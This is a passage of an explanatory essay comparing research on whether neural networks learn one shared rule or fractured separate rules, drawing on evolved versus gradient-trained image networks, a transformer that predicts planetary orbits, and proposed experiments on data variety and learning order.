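The evolved network's units produce orderly pictures. Only 24 are distinct, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's units produce many more distinct pictures, full of irregular fine detail. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights and redrew the skull. In the evolved network, varying one weight opened and closed the mouth and varying another made the skull wink, whereas in the trained network such changes usually just distorted the picture. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. Varying one weight in the evolved apple network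 swung the apple's stem from side to side.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network looked disordered only because they had examined it unit by unit. They redrew its layers along the directions in which their values varied most, which made the pictures only slightly more regular. They also changed groups of weights along random directions, which again distorted the trained skull and mostly preserved the evolved one's symmetry. The disorder persisted when they used a more standard type of unit. These checks make that explanation unlikely, but random directions could still miss a particular combination of weights that opens the mouth.

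A more serious objection is that learning the symmetry would not have helped the trained network. Its training data contained every pixel of one picture, so it never had to predict a half it hadn't seen, and the training error measured only the accuracy of the colours. If the argument for unity is right, the pressure to share one rule across both halves should be weak here. The experiment shows that perfect outputs don't guarantee a shared rule, but it is little evidence of what happens when a network has to learn from many different pictures.

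The two networks' histories also differed in several ways. People had chosen the evolved network's ancestors, probably preferring regular patterns, and its wiring had grown along with the picture. The trained network started with connections between all the units in neighbouring layers. When Kumar and colleagues instead trained the evolved network's original, sparser wiring from random weights, all three attempts got stuck before reproducing the skull. A simple symmetrical solution existed for that wiring, so these failures are direct evidence against assuming that training always finds the simpler solution.

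Kumar and colleagues describe their work as a position paper in a toy domain, and they don't claim that every form of gradient descent causes fractures. Their examples from larger models are suggestive at most. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed to replace the words at the same positions in a sentence. An image generator added an extra thumb to a man's hand in all three attempts but failed all three times with an ape's hand. Such failures could occur because the model uses a separate procedure for each case, but they could also occur if it uses a single procedure that conflicts with its strong tendency to produce grammatical sentences or typical-looking apes.

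### One law of gravity or several

Planetary orbits offer a cleaner test, because one known law covers every case. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force between a planet and its sun,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits makes the same step from Kepler to Newton.

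Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, with suns of different masses and up to ten planets each. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect on new solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999.

To see what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained a separate copy of it on each of 100 small datasets for new tasks. In each dataset, the answer was a simple function of the planets' positions, velocities and masses. If the network already represented orbits in those terms, the copies should have made similar predictions for planets in similar states. Instead, they often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

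They also trained the network to predict the force on a planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
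|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The search for formulas worked when the predictions were good. It found the correct law every time from the predictions of a simple comparison method that received the true positions, velocities and masses. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

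That conclusion goes too far. The five "galaxies" were each a random selection of 1,000 predictions from the same test set. Nothing systematic distinguished one from another, so the network had no cue to switch laws. The search would also have found a different formula in each sample if the network's predictions followed no neat formula at all. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law, but weak evidence that it had a patchwork of laws.

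The force is also hard to infer for a reason unrelated to fragmentation. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two true forces from each test orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass, and the formula was still wrong. For our solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass from the problem. The bad predictions there are therefore more convincing evidence of failure.

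Their results on Othello suggest another explanation for such failures. When networks trained on the game had to learn new tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. The set of legal moves is a coarser concept than the full board, but a network could apply it consistently in every game. Training on Othello also helped with some new tasks that depend on the board. A transformer that had learned to predict moves was 96% accurate at judging which player had more discs, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

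### How the orbit network received its data

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of numbers, random at first. Neighbouring bins therefore started out as unrelated as distant ones, and the network had to learn their order from the data. After training, a linear readout of position from these lists reached an R² of only 0.86. Without an accurate representation of position, a network can't calculate distances or forces. But this network may have represented position in a form that a linear readout misses, and its accurate orbit predictions suggest that it had good information about position somewhere.

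Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as continuous numbers. They added noise to the inputs during training so the networks would learn to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

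The reason is visible in the equation for the next position. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

A network given only two of a planet's positions still needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. If it has a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it, and networks that did this made better long-range predictions.

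An ellipse rule is also a single rule, so failing to find Newton's law inside a network doesn't show that the network has many laws. But these experiments don't show that a network can apply one law across contexts, because Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, which made the acceleration depend only on the planet's position. A closer test would vary the sun's mass and check whether the same representation of force still worked after correcting for the mass. Their evidence also comes only from linear probes, without interventions.

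### Scale, variety and order

Making a network larger affects the two arguments in different ways. It weakens the claim that limited capacity forces concepts together, since a larger network has room for more separate rules. Johnston and Fusi found that changing their network's width and depth made little difference to the shared code. More data can matter more than more units. In a simplified version of the orbit problem, Liu and colleagues measured how well a network learned the order of its position bins and found that the error followed

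1 − R² ∝ V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Giving each bin a longer list of numbers stopped helping after about eight.

More data won't help much if some contexts still have almost no examples. Kumar and colleagues expect fractures to survive mainly where examples are rare, such as at the frontiers of science, even if a model has unified common skills like adding. They also suggest testing the effect of variety directly by training one network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and many more, and checking whether symmetry moves from the output into the earlier layers. If the argument for unity is right, symmetry should move into those layers at some point. If extra skulls only add more irregular detail, that would count against the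 argument even in a case where every example shares the same rule.

The claim that nothing merges separate rules depends most on the order of learning. In the evolved skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th generations, well before anything looked like a skull, and later features built on it. The trained network learned the whole picture at once. Kumar and colleagues think language models may face a similar problem because they learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model that needs arithmetic for calculus before it has a reliable general method may develop a special version for calculus, which it later has to merge with the general one.

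This is plausible, but the skull comparison can't separate the effect of order from the effects of human choice and of wiring that grows during evolution. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, who used the same evolutionary method to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming directly at a target can produce larger networks even without gradient descent. To isolate order, an experimenter could train copies of one network on the same arithmetic and calculus examples, giving some copies arithmetic first and others a mix of the two. Once all the copies did equally well, the experimenter could use only calculus problems to teach each copy a new method of adding, then test whether it also used that method in physics.
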